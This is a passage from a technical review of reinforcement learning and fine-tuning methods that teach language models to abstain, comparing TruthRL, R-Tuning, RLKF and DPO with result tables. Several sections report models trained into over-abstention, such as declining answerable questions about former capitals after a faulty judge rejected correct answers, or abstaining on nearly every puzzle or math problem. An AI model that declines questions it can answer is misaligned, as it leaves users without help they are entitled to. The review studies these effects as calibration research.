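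Changing the reward for abstaining also affects the other responses. Pan and colleagues tried setting it to 1 − 2q, where q is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. In the hard group above, this raises the abstention reward from 0 to 0.33, which raises the group average and lowers the advantage of a correct answer from 1.25 to 1.17. Accuracy across their test sets dropped from 67.1% to 66.3%. Their final method, TIAR, therefore keeps the original rewards and adds 1 − 2q directly to the advantage of each abstention. The ordinary ternary reward already includes a weaker version of this adjustment, because an abstention's advantage before division by the standard deviation is 1 − 2q multiplied by the share of responses that attempt an answer. TIAR scored higher than the ordinary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, with one training run per method, so there is little evidence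 that strengthening the signal helps.

### Why groups must already contain abstentions

GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces. Suppose all eight responses are answers, two right and six wrong. With λ = 1, the right answers get +1.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. With λ = 10, they get +8.25 and −2.75. The higher penalty makes the training step larger, but it still pushes the model from wrong answers towards right ones, not towards abstaining.

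Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) show this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* with a reward of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where t is the answering threshold. Raising t lowers the reward of every answer by the same amount. If the group contains only answers, the group average also falls by that amount, so each answer's reward relative to the average stays the same.

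A model that abstains on a question 1% of the time will produce at least one abstention in only about 8% of groups of eight responses, and in 47% of groups of 64. Larger groups help, and so does making abstention more common at the start of training. Prompts in these experiments usually tell the model that it may say "I don't know", and some developers first fine-tune it on examples of abstention.

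GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, the abstentions get +1 and the wrong answers −1 after division, whether the penalty λ is 1 or 10. λ affects the advantages only when correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions all appear in the same group. Yue and Vance left out the division when they tested a larger reward for abstaining, and Terven and colleagues left it out throughout.

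### What carries over to new questions

Training on a question directly changes only how the model responds to that question, so to abstain sensibly on new ones, it must learn some general sign that it is likely to be wrong. To test what that sign might be, Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 750 questions from each of three factual question sets, scoring responses against an answer key. They then tested the models on about 750 new questions per set.

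On a 100-point version of the reward, the trained models scored an average of 0.8 points below a rule applied to the untrained models, and they scored below it in all six combinations of model and question set. The rule samples 32 answers to every question and abstains where the answers agree least, matching the trained model's overall abstention rate. Training changed the answers to about 1.5 of every 100 new questions from wrong to right, and to about 1.3 from right to wrong.

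Training therefore seems to teach the model to act on uncertainty it already has. This is useful in practice because the trained model chooses whether to answer or abstain in one response, while the rule needs 32. But if the untrained model gives the same wrong answer every time, its consistency doesn't reveal the error, and training on other questions can do little to correct this.

Models can also learn to abstain on a whole category of questions when the scorer rejects correct answers to them. Yue and Vance replaced the answer key with another language model as judge, set to accept only answers it rated almost certainly right. The training set had 17 questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12. The test questions covered 187 such capitals that Llama could name before training. After training, it abstained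 on 98% of them, though it still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had declined.

The researchers then set the scorer's verdicts on those twelve answers by hand and changed nothing else. Llama abstained on 5% of the former capitals when the scorer accepted all twelve and on 90% when it rejected all twelve. A ternary reward avoids stored labels, but it still depends on correct scoring, and a few consistent scoring mistakes can affect whether the model abstains on many questions.

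### Raising the penalty on puzzles, mathematics and medicine

Mohamadi and colleagues call training with the +1, 0, −λ reward Reinforced Hesitation. They introduced it because they found that eleven leading models hardly ever abstained when only told about penalties. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the models abstained, whatever the stated penalty. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a few abstained more when penalties were stated. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions with no stated penalty and on 20.8% when an error lost 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the eleven models' accuracy on GPQA ranged from 24% to 74%, so even GPT-4o answered far too often.

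Some models appeared to identify the risk of a wrong answer but answered anyway. On an ambiguous arithmetic problem with a penalty of 5 for a wrong answer, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest response, then gave a wrong number.

Mohamadi and colleagues' main experiment used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from their statements. The researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven characters, about a third of them hard, at wrong-answer penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

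With no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. Penalties of 1 to 5 reduced errors to a few percent or less. With λ = 1, the model abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and 60% of hard ones. Its accuracy on the puzzles it answered rose from 84% at λ = 0 to 95% at λ = 1, 97% at λ = 2 and over 99% at λ = 10.

In the run with λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80. By step 300, it abstained on only about 10% of easy puzzles but still on more than 95% of hard ones. This recovery suggests that the model hadn't lost the ability to solve the easy puzzles. A developer who stopped the run at step 80 would have ended up with a nearly useless model.

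With λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle and did not recover. Under the same penalty, the λ = 10 model scored 0.56 points per puzzle, while abstaining on everything scores 0. The total abstention therefore looks like a failure of training, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theory of this kind of failure.

In its puzzle responses at λ = 0, the model sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then answered anyway, whereas at λ = 1 it wrote much the same and then abstained. Of 44 abstentions the researchers examined, 59% cited time or effort. The prompt had told the model to abstain if it couldn't reach an answer within about 4,000 tokens, so the puzzles test when the model gives up a search at least as much as whether it lacks knowledge.

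For their experiment on competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B on the two hardest levels of the MATH problem set. They tested each model on 2,538 problems, with 16 responses to each. The last column of the table shows how often the λ = 0 model solved the problems on which each model abstained at least half the time.

| λ | Answering threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Conditional accuracy | λ = 0 model's accuracy on the abstained problems |
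|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% | 75.2% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The λ = 0 model solved only a third of the problems on which the penalized model abstained, compared with 88.5% of all problems. The abstentions were therefore well placed, though by that measure about a third were unnecessary.

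Later reductions in errors sacrificed many more correct answers. Raising λ from 5 to 10 removed 2.5 points of errors and 19 points of correct answers, or nearly eight correct answers for each error avoided. That is worthwhile if an error really does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not otherwise. On the problems where the λ = 10 model abstained, the λ = 0 model was right three times out of four. This is still below the 91% threshold, so the penalty makes abstaining worthwhile even though many of these abstentions are unnecessary.

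The researchers scored all five MATH models at each of the five penalties, and the model trained at the same penalty came first in only three of the five cases. With a penalty of 5, the λ = 2 model did slightly better than the λ = 5 model. The researchers also used the test problems to choose which training step to report, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

Puzzles and mathematics depend mainly on reasoning, so the medical experiment is a closer test of whether a model admits missing knowledge. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. At λ = 0, it answered 50.1% of the test questions correctly and 49.9% wrongly. At λ = 1, wrong answers fell to 21.9%, but correct answers also fell, to 31.9%. At λ = 5, the model answered only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. Results were similar on a separate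 medical exam with much longer questions.

Abstentions were also less accurately targeted on the medical questions than on MATH. On the medical questions where the λ = 1 model usually abstained, the λ = 0 model was right 37.6% of the time, only 12.5 percentage points below its overall accuracy, compared with a gap of 55 points on MATH. Lucky guesses on the four-option medical questions explain part of the difference, but wrong medical answers also seem to have been harder for the model to detect.

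At λ = 10, the medical model abstained on more than 99% of questions. This is easier to justify than the near-total abstention on the puzzles. None of the medical models reached a conditional accuracy of 90.9%, so very few questions may have been worth answering at that penalty.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Training a separate model for every penalty is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model on MATH that would adjust to a penalty given in the prompt. For each training problem, they picked the penalty λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, included it in the prompt and used it in the reward. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models.

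A model that ignores the stated penalty can still do fairly well under this training. Its expected reward is the same as if λ were always 3.6, the average of the five values, so it can learn a single compromise between them. Another model, trained with λ fixed at 3.6, slightly outperformed the one that was told the penalty.

Terven and colleagues ran a similar comparison on factual questions with the larger Qwen3 14B. Each training prompt stated one of three answering thresholds. In one version the reward used the stated threshold, and in a control it always used 75%. Using the stated threshold gave a higher average score, but one of three training runs showed the reverse, and the 99% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by 2.0 percentage points in the first version and 2.2 in the control. The small drop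 in coverage therefore didn't depend on the reward changing with the stated threshold.

### Asking again or passing the question on

When one model abstains, another can still answer. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each problem to the λ = 10 model first, then to the λ = 5, 2, 1 and 0 models in turn until one answered. The table compares this method with others on MATH.

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Average responses per problem |
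|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 model alone | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 1 |
| λ = 1 model alone | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 1 |
| Passing on, ending with λ = 1 | 88.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |
| Passing on, ending with λ = 0 | 90.0% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 1.58 |
| Majority vote over 16 responses from the λ = 0 model | 91.1% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 16 |

Passing problems from one model to the next, ending with the λ = 1 model, gives as many correct answers as the λ = 0 model and 40% fewer errors. But the λ = 1 model does nearly as well alone and doesn't require training three others. The full sequence is nearly as accurate as the majority vote and uses about a tenth as many responses.

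Asking the same model again is simpler. The λ = 1 model solved 77.5% of the puzzles on the first attempt and 92.5% when the researchers repeated the question after each abstention, for up to 64 attempts. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and the model solved roughly four in five of the puzzles it no longer abstained on. On MATH, allowing up to 16 attempts raised accuracy from 87.6% to 90.3%, with an average of 1.43 responses per problem.

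These gains depend on whether a new attempt can find a better line of reasoning. If a model never learned someone's birthday, asking again gives it no new information, and each repetition is another chance for it to replace its abstention with a guess.

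## Which method keeps more correct answers in direct comparisons?

Reinforcement learning usually keeps more correct answers than fine-tuning on abstention labels when researchers train the same model both ways. Most of these comparisons use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and short questions with checkable answers. They also change several things at once, such as how strict the labels are and how much training each model gets, so they are better evidence about particular training recipes than about the two methods in general.

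### The first comparisons, in 2024

Cheng and colleagues tested several training methods on one set of abstention labels. They sampled ten responses to each TriviaQA question from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and labeled a question known only if all ten were correct. If the model is right with probability p on each attempt, a question is labeled known with probability p^10, so known and unknown are equally likely when p is 93.3%. That threshold corresponds to an error penalty of about 14, compared with about 0.07 if a question is labeled unknown only when all ten attempts fail.

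One model learned from the labels through ordinary SFT. For the other methods, the researchers fine-tuned a model on half the labels, had it answer the remaining questions, and paired a better response with a worse one. On known questions, the better response was a correct answer and the worse one was "I don't know". On unknown questions, "I don't know" was better and a wrong answer was worse. They used these pairs in three ways:

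- Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The model writes nothing new during this training.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. The model writes new responses, and a second network trained on the pairs, called a reward model, scores them.
- Best-of-ten sampling doesn't train the fine-tuned model any further. It writes ten responses to each test question and the reward model picks one.

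The table gives each result as a share of all test questions. The models trained only on TriviaQA, so the results on Natural Questions show how well the training carries over.

| Method | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: abstained on questions labeled unknown | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: abstained on questions labeled unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 19.8% | 41.7% |
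| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 15.9% | 54.0% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 20.9% | 45.6% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 23.1% | 42.1% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 40.6% | 20.6% | 47.4% |

SFT gave the fewest correct answers on both test sets. On TriviaQA, the fine-tuned model answered about 35% of the questions and got 83% of those right, but it abstained on 43% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly ten times out of ten. The methods that used pairs gave 7 to 11 percentage points more correct answers. (The 45.1% that Zhu and colleagues cite as the original model's accuracy is really the share of questions it got right in all ten attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt was probably higher.)

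Cheng and colleagues' main measure adds correct answers to abstentions on questions labeled unknown. By this measure, all three methods that used pairs beat SFT on TriviaQA, but SFT beat all three on Natural Questions, with 69.9% against 65.2% to 68.0%. The measure depends heavily on the label rule, which labels a question unknown even if the original model got it right nine times out of ten, so abstaining on it counts as a success.

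The pairs may have helped because they include unnecessary abstentions as examples of what not to do, whereas SFT only gives the model responses to copy. But every method that used pairs also started from a fine-tuned model and added a second stage of training or selection. SFT also lost some correct answers because of the strict label rule. When the researchers required fewer than ten correct attempts, the fine-tuned model gave more correct answers.

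The same experiments support Goldberg's warning about copying another model's "I don't know". Llama answered only 18.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly after fine-tuning on labels made for Mistral 7B, and 8.9% after fine-tuning on labels made for Baichuan 2 7B. Both label sets also contained more abstentions, so the drop isn't entirely due to using another model's labels.

*Rejection Improves Reliability* introduced a method called reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). The researchers sampled several responses to each arithmetic question from the same Llama model and ranked pairs of them:

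- if every response was correct, a correct answer ranked above an abstention
- if only some were correct, a correct answer ranked above a wrong one
- if none were correct, an abstention ranked above a wrong answer

RLKF trains a reward model on pairs of better and worse responses, then uses that model to train Llama with PPO. The paper compares RLKF with SFT on the better response from each pair, and with PPO using a simple reward of +1, 0 and −1. The table includes results on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

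| Method | Arithmetic: correct | Wrong | Abstained | GSM8K: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious prompt only | 24.1% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 10.4% | 35.7% | 53.9% |
| SFT | 52.4% | 37.8% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 15.5% | 79.8% |
| PPO with +1, 0, −1 | 27.6% | 32.4% | 40.0% | 8.6% | 40.4% | 51.0% |
| RLKF | 31.9% | 11.9% | 56.2% | 17.0% | 40.4% | 42.6% |

SFT gave far more correct answers on arithmetic, probably because training on correct solutions improved the model's arithmetic. RLKF made less than a third as many errors and had the higher truthfulness score (accuracy minus error rate), +20.0 against +14.6.

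On GSM8K, the SFT model abstained on four out of five questions, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. But the comparison was uneven because the SFT model trained only on arithmetic, while RLKF's training included GSM8K questions without their answers, treating agreement among the model's responses as a sign that it knew the answer. RLKF made so many errors on GSM8K that its truthfulness score, −23.4, was below SFT's −10.8.

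PPO with the simple ternary reward barely improved on the cautious prompt. A reward with the same three levels later worked well in TruthRL, so the levels alone don't guarantee a good result.

### TruthRL against seven alternatives

Wei and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained both models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. They then tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two contain questions that require combining several facts. TruthRL is GRPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. The main alternatives were:

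- ordinary SFT on the reference answers
- R-Tuning, which here means SFT with "I don't know" as the answer to any question the model failed 256 times out of 256
- rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which uses the same labels but has the model imitate its own reasoning, choosing examples that ended in the correct answer or, for unknown questions, in "I don't know"
- RLKF
- GRPO with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else

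They also tested prompting and a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The table shows averages over the four test sets, with and without retrieved documents. Each cell gives, in order, accuracy, error rate and conditional accuracy, which is calculated from the first two.

| Method | Llama, documents | Llama, no documents | Qwen, documents | Qwen, no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
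| Prompt only | 37.7 / 54.1 / 41% | 32.1 / 53.1 / 38% | 38.6 / 46.5 / 45% | 22.7 / 61.4 / 27% |
| SFT | 41.1 / 58.9 / 41% | 24.8 / 75.2 / 25% | 40.9 / 59.1 / 41% | 21.3 / 78.7 / 21% |
| RFT | 37.7 / 53.5 / 41% | 31.7 / 56.8 / 36% | 41.1 / 30.2 / 58% | 23.8 / 48.4 / 33% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 / 48.8 / 45% | 19.9 / 33.5 / 37% | 37.7 / 35.6 / 51% | 9.8 / 11.3 / 46% |
| RLKF | 37.0 / 35.4 / 51% | 24.9 / 34.7 / 42% | 31.3 / 18.7 / 63% | 16.5 / 39.1 / 30% |
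| Binary reward | 52.2 / 47.7 / 52% | 36.7 / 63.3 / 37% | 47.9 / 50.1 / 49% | 28.6 / 70.6 / 29% |
| TruthRL | 44.4 / 18.8 / 70% | 31.0 / 20.5 / 60% | 37.6 / 14.6 / 72% | 18.6 / 12.9 / 59% |

The fairest comparison is Llama without documents, where TruthRL and R-Tuning answered nearly the same share of questions (51.5% and 53.4%). TruthRL got 31.0% of all questions right and R-Tuning got 19.9%. For Qwen with documents, the two methods gave almost the same number of correct answers, but R-Tuning made more than twice as many errors.

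On CRAG, with documents provided, TruthRL raised Llama's accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut its error rate from 43.5% to 19.4%. Conditional accuracy was about 74% with TruthRL, compared with 59% for R-Tuning and 60% for the binary reward.

The binary reward gave the most correct answers in all four settings because it taught the models to answer almost everything. For Llama with documents, choosing TruthRL over the binary reward means losing 7.8 percentage points of correct answers to avoid 28.9 points of errors. This is worthwhile if the harm of an error is more than about 0.27 times the benefit of a correct answer. This break-even point ranges from 0.13 to 0.29 across the four settings, so the binary reward is preferable only if errors matter much less than correct answers.

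TruthRL can reduce the number of questions a model answers correctly. Without documents, Qwen answered 22.7% of questions correctly with prompting alone and 18.6% after TruthRL. R-Tuning also had slightly higher truthfulness scores than TruthRL for this model on Natural Questions (−0.9 against −1.6) and MuSiQue (−0.7 against −1.7). But on Natural Questions, TruthRL gave twice as many correct answers and twice as many wrong answers as R-Tuning. A model that abstained on every question would score 0 and beat both, so these small differences in score are weak evidence of which model is more useful.

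TruthRL did particularly well on CRAG questions that name the possible answers, such as those asking which of two things is larger. It answered 68.9% correctly and abstained on 14.6%, while R-Tuning answered 50.5% correctly and abstained on 5.8%. Most of TruthRL's advantage here came from answering correctly more often.

TruthRL raised the truthfulness score at every model size tested, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, with larger gains for the small models. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy averaged 50.7% before training and 50.9% after, while errors fell from 28.6% to 21.0%. The comparisons with R-Tuning cover only the two smaller models in the table.

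### Which differences matter?

TruthRL differs from R-Tuning in its reward structure, its training on the model's own responses, the amount of computation it uses, and its lack of fixed labels. Other experiments by Wei and colleagues separate the effects of some of these differences.

The binary and ternary versions both use GRPO on the same questions, so they differ only in how they reward answers. Llama almost never abstained with the binary reward, but with the ternary reward it abstained on over a third of questions and made fewer than half as many errors. So reinforcement learning doesn't teach abstention unless abstaining earns a higher reward than a wrong answer.

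The reward for abstaining matters too. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for saying "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 percentage points of errors and lost only 1.1 points of correct answers. Raising it again to +0.5 removed 3.6 points of errors but lost 6.1 points of correct answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but their truthfulness score, like that reward, favors answering whenever the chance of being correct is above 50%. If one error cancels three correct answers, which corresponds to a 75% threshold, the model trained with +0.5 scores slightly higher than the one trained with 0.

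The researchers added their 256-attempt labels to each reward to test whether labels would help reinforcement learning. On questions labeled unknown, abstaining earned +1 and any other response earned −1. The table gives Llama's averages with documents. Accuracy is calculated from the published truthfulness scores and error rates.

| Reward | Accuracy | Error rate | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
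| Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | +4.5 |
| Binary with labels | 50.0% | 38.3% | +11.7 |
| Ternary | 44.4% | 18.8% | +25.6 |
| Ternary with labels | 42.1% | 18.9% | +23.2 |

The labels helped the binary reward but not the ternary one. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because the labels stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes. If the model learns the answer to a question labeled unknown, it loses a point for answering correctly. The difference between the two ternary versions is small enough that it might instead be due to chance.

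The second and third rows of the table are useful for comparing labels with a ternary reward, because both models learned from their own responses through GRPO. The model that relied on labels made twice as many errors, which suggests that these labels are a poor guide to when to abstain, even without SFT. The comparison doesn't show whether this is because the labels go out of date or because the rule is too lenient.

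The 256-attempt rule trains the model to answer even where almost every answer will be wrong. Wei and colleagues score every method as though 50% were the right threshold. The ternary reward uses that threshold, so the scoring puts R-Tuning at a disadvantage. They did not test R-Tuning with labels based on the same threshold. The 256-attempt rule could explain why R-Tuning abstained on only 11% of questions for Llama with documents, but not why it abstained on 79% for Qwen without them.

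Learning from the model's own responses also appears to matter, especially on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers tested the CRAG-trained models on GSM8K.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| SFT | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| RFT | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% of these problems, even though the original model could solve most of them. Both R-Tuning and ordinary SFT train the model on reference answers without its own reasoning, which probably damaged its ability to work through a problem. Ordinary SFT reduced accuracy to 16.3% without any abstention labels, so the R-Tuning result may not just be abstention spreading to questions the model can answer. RFT used the same 256-attempt rule as R-Tuning but trained on the model's own reasoning, and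 it kept nearly all the correct answers. So supervised training doesn't have to ruin performance on other tasks, though RFT taught Llama very little about when to abstain.

The last comparison is between training on stored responses and training on new ones. Wei and colleagues used the 256-attempt labels to make preference pairs for DPO. The pairs ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer on unknown questions, and a correct answer above a wrong one on the rest. They also repeated the process, each time with new pairs from the updated model. The results below are Llama's averages with documents.

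| Training | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one round | 41.0% | 51.1% |
| Repeated DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% |
| Repeated DPO, round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% |
| Repeated DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Repeated DPO gave as many correct answers as TruthRL by the third round but still made far more errors. The fourth round undid much of the improvement. Fresh responses seem to help, but this experiment doesn't isolate their effect. DPO depended on the lenient labels and never treated an unnecessary abstention as the worse response, while TruthRL scored every response as it was written.

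The methods did not use equal computation in any of these experiments. R-Tuning needs 256 responses per question to make the labels, then trains for one pass through the fixed answers. TruthRL doesn't need these labels, but it generates and scores new responses throughout training. A longer or better-tuned supervised run might narrow the gap, although Wei and colleagues tried different learning rates, batch sizes and one to three passes through the data.

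TruthRL also depends on a good scorer. When the researchers replaced the language model that judged answers during training with simple matching rules, the error rate on CRAG fell to 3.6%, but accuracy fell to about zero because the model had learned to abstain on nearly everything. The choice of scorer therefore affected the number of correct answers much more than the choice between TruthRL and R-Tuning did. Changing the judge at test time had less effect. Three different judges gave TruthRL truthfulness scores between 35.6 and 39.7 on CRAG, and R-Tuning scores between 14.9 and 18.0.

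### A rerun at matched coverage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained R-Tuning and TruthRL under more similar conditions. They used three models (Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B) and three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA). They trained separately for each of the nine pairings of model and question set, and both methods started from the same model and the same training questions. None of the models had documents to read.

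The rerun used R-Tuning's main version, which keeps the reference answers and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", and counted "unsure" as an abstention. R-Tuning's one-attempt rule has the same 50% threshold as TruthRL's reward, so the rerun avoids the lenient label rule in Wei and colleagues' comparison.

TruthRL still kept more correct answers in eight of the nine combinations. On average it answered 42.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 31.0% for R-Tuning. It also answered more questions, 55.8% against 42.7%, and made slightly more errors as a share of all questions, 13.7% against 11.7%. (The accuracy and error figures are calculated from the published coverage and error rates.)

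This difference in coverage makes it hard to tell which model was better at choosing when to abstain, so the researchers compared each trained model with the untrained one plus an outside filter. The filter samples ten extra answers to each question and withholds the model's answer where those ten disagree most, so that exactly as many questions are answered as by the trained model. The table also includes UCPO, another reinforcement learning method, which changes the training signal for abstentions according to how uncertain the model is.

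| Method | Average coverage | Conditional accuracy, trained model | Conditional accuracy, untrained model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7% | 71.0% | 76.4% |
| TruthRL | 55.8% | 73.1% | 68.7% |
| UCPO | 41.4% | 68.0% | 75.4% |

R-Tuning did worse than the filter in all nine combinations, and TruthRL did better in eight. At the same coverage, higher conditional accuracy means more correct answers, so this is good evidence that TruthRL beats this version of R-Tuning for reasons other than how often it answers.

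UCPO also did worse than the filter on average, and it gave slightly fewer correct answers than R-Tuning (29.5% against 31.0%). On PopQA, the two Qwen models trained with UCPO answered about 40% of questions and got most of those wrong. This may be because UCPO gives no training signal unless a group contains both correct and wrong answers, so nothing encourages the model to abstain on a question it fails every time. These results show that reinforcement learning with an abstention option isn't always better than supervised labels.

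Zhang, Wang and colleagues also worked out why TruthRL beat the filter. Once a model has been trained, the number of errors left is

errors before training − net errors corrected − original errors replaced by abstentions.

Out of every 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the untrained Qwen2.5 model gets about 398 wrong. TruthRL abstains on 273 questions, about 235 of which the untrained model got wrong. Training also corrects a net 45 errors, counting wrong answers that became right minus right answers that became wrong. That leaves 118 errors among 727 answers, or 16.2%. The filter also withholds 273 answers, about 237 of them wrong, but it can't correct any, so it leaves 161 errors, or 22.1%.

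The same pattern held on average across the nine combinations. The untrained model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions where TruthRL abstained, and on 84.6% of those where the filter withheld an answer. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, not better decisions about when to abstain. A model trained with the binary reward, with an external filter added after training, did about as well as TruthRL.

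A ternary reward reinforces both correct answers and well-placed abstentions. The main version of R-Tuning, the SFT method, may instead make the model's answers worse because it trains the model on facts it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues found can damage its existing knowledge. The researchers didn't publish the same breakdown for R-Tuning, so its lower accuracy could come from worse answers, badly placed abstentions or both.

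The abstention reward had less effect on coverage in most of the rerun than in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Changing it from −0.5 to +0.5 moved TruthRL's coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations, whereas in the original CRAG experiment coverage fell from 84.6% to 66.3%. The two studies used different questions, and the original test included documents. Even so, a developer can't rely on this setting to control how many questions a model answers.

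### How much could be chance?

Terven and colleagues ran each of their reinforcement learning setups three times, changing only the random seed. They made three comparisons on Qwen3 14B, each between two versions of training with an error penalty. In all three, which version did better depended on the seed. For example, comparing each response with seven others instead of three lowered the average score by 0.020 with one seed and raised it by 0.015 and 0.029 with the other two.

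Their larger comparison gave more consistent results. In earlier experiments on three models and two question sets, they compared training with a reward that penalized errors to training with an ordinary binary reward. When the scoring also penalized errors, the models trained with the penalty did better in all six combinations, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. However, those models scored above zero, the score for always abstaining, in only one combination, Qwen3 14B on TriviaQA.

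Neither Wei and colleagues nor Zhang, Wang and colleagues report how much their results vary between repeated runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap in correct answers between TruthRL and R-Tuning on Llama without documents, especially since the rerun found a similar average gap. It could more easily explain differences of one or two points, such as R-Tuning's lead on Natural Questions or the small loss from adding labels to the ternary reward.

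## Does supervised abstention training help before reinforcement learning?

A short supervised phase can help a model that almost never abstains, because it gives reinforcement learning some abstentions to reward. It can also damage the model's ability to answer, and in the most direct test so far, the damage outweighed the benefit. Changing the prompt makes many models abstain often enough that they may not need abstention labels.

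Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain even if it rarely does so at first. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on school math problems with no supervised phase, using a prompt that allowed "I don't know". The model abstained on 2% of problems before training and on at least 99% after training with a high penalty for wrong answers. The case for supervised examples is stronger for models whose initial abstention rate is much closer to zero.

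### Random labels, R-Tuning labels or none

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, compared three starting points for GRPO, using IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B:

- no supervised phase
- SFT with 30% of the training answers, chosen at random, replaced by "I don't know"
- SFT with R-Tuning labels, which put "I don't know" on every question the model had got wrong

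Random labels sound perverse, but they fit Schulman's idea that imitation should teach a model how to abstain and reinforcement learning when.

The reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for abstaining. The table gives results on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, to which the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell shows the percentages correct, wrong and abstained.

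| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Granite, no supervised phase | Granite, random labels | Granite, R-Tuning labels | Qwen, no supervised phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 39 / 58 / 3 | 48 / 46 / 4 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 39 / 40 / 21 | 47 / 45 / 8 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 13 / 14 / 73 | 47 / 46 / 7 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
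| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | – | – | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

With an abstention reward of −0.5, a blind guess among four options scores the same on average as abstaining, so never abstaining is reasonable. Without a supervised phase, Granite abstained on 7% of questions at a reward of −0.25, 78% at 0 and 100% at 0.3. Qwen changed much more gradually. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that changing the reward had hardly any effect in most of their runs with larger models, so a value that works for one model is a poor guide to what will work for another.

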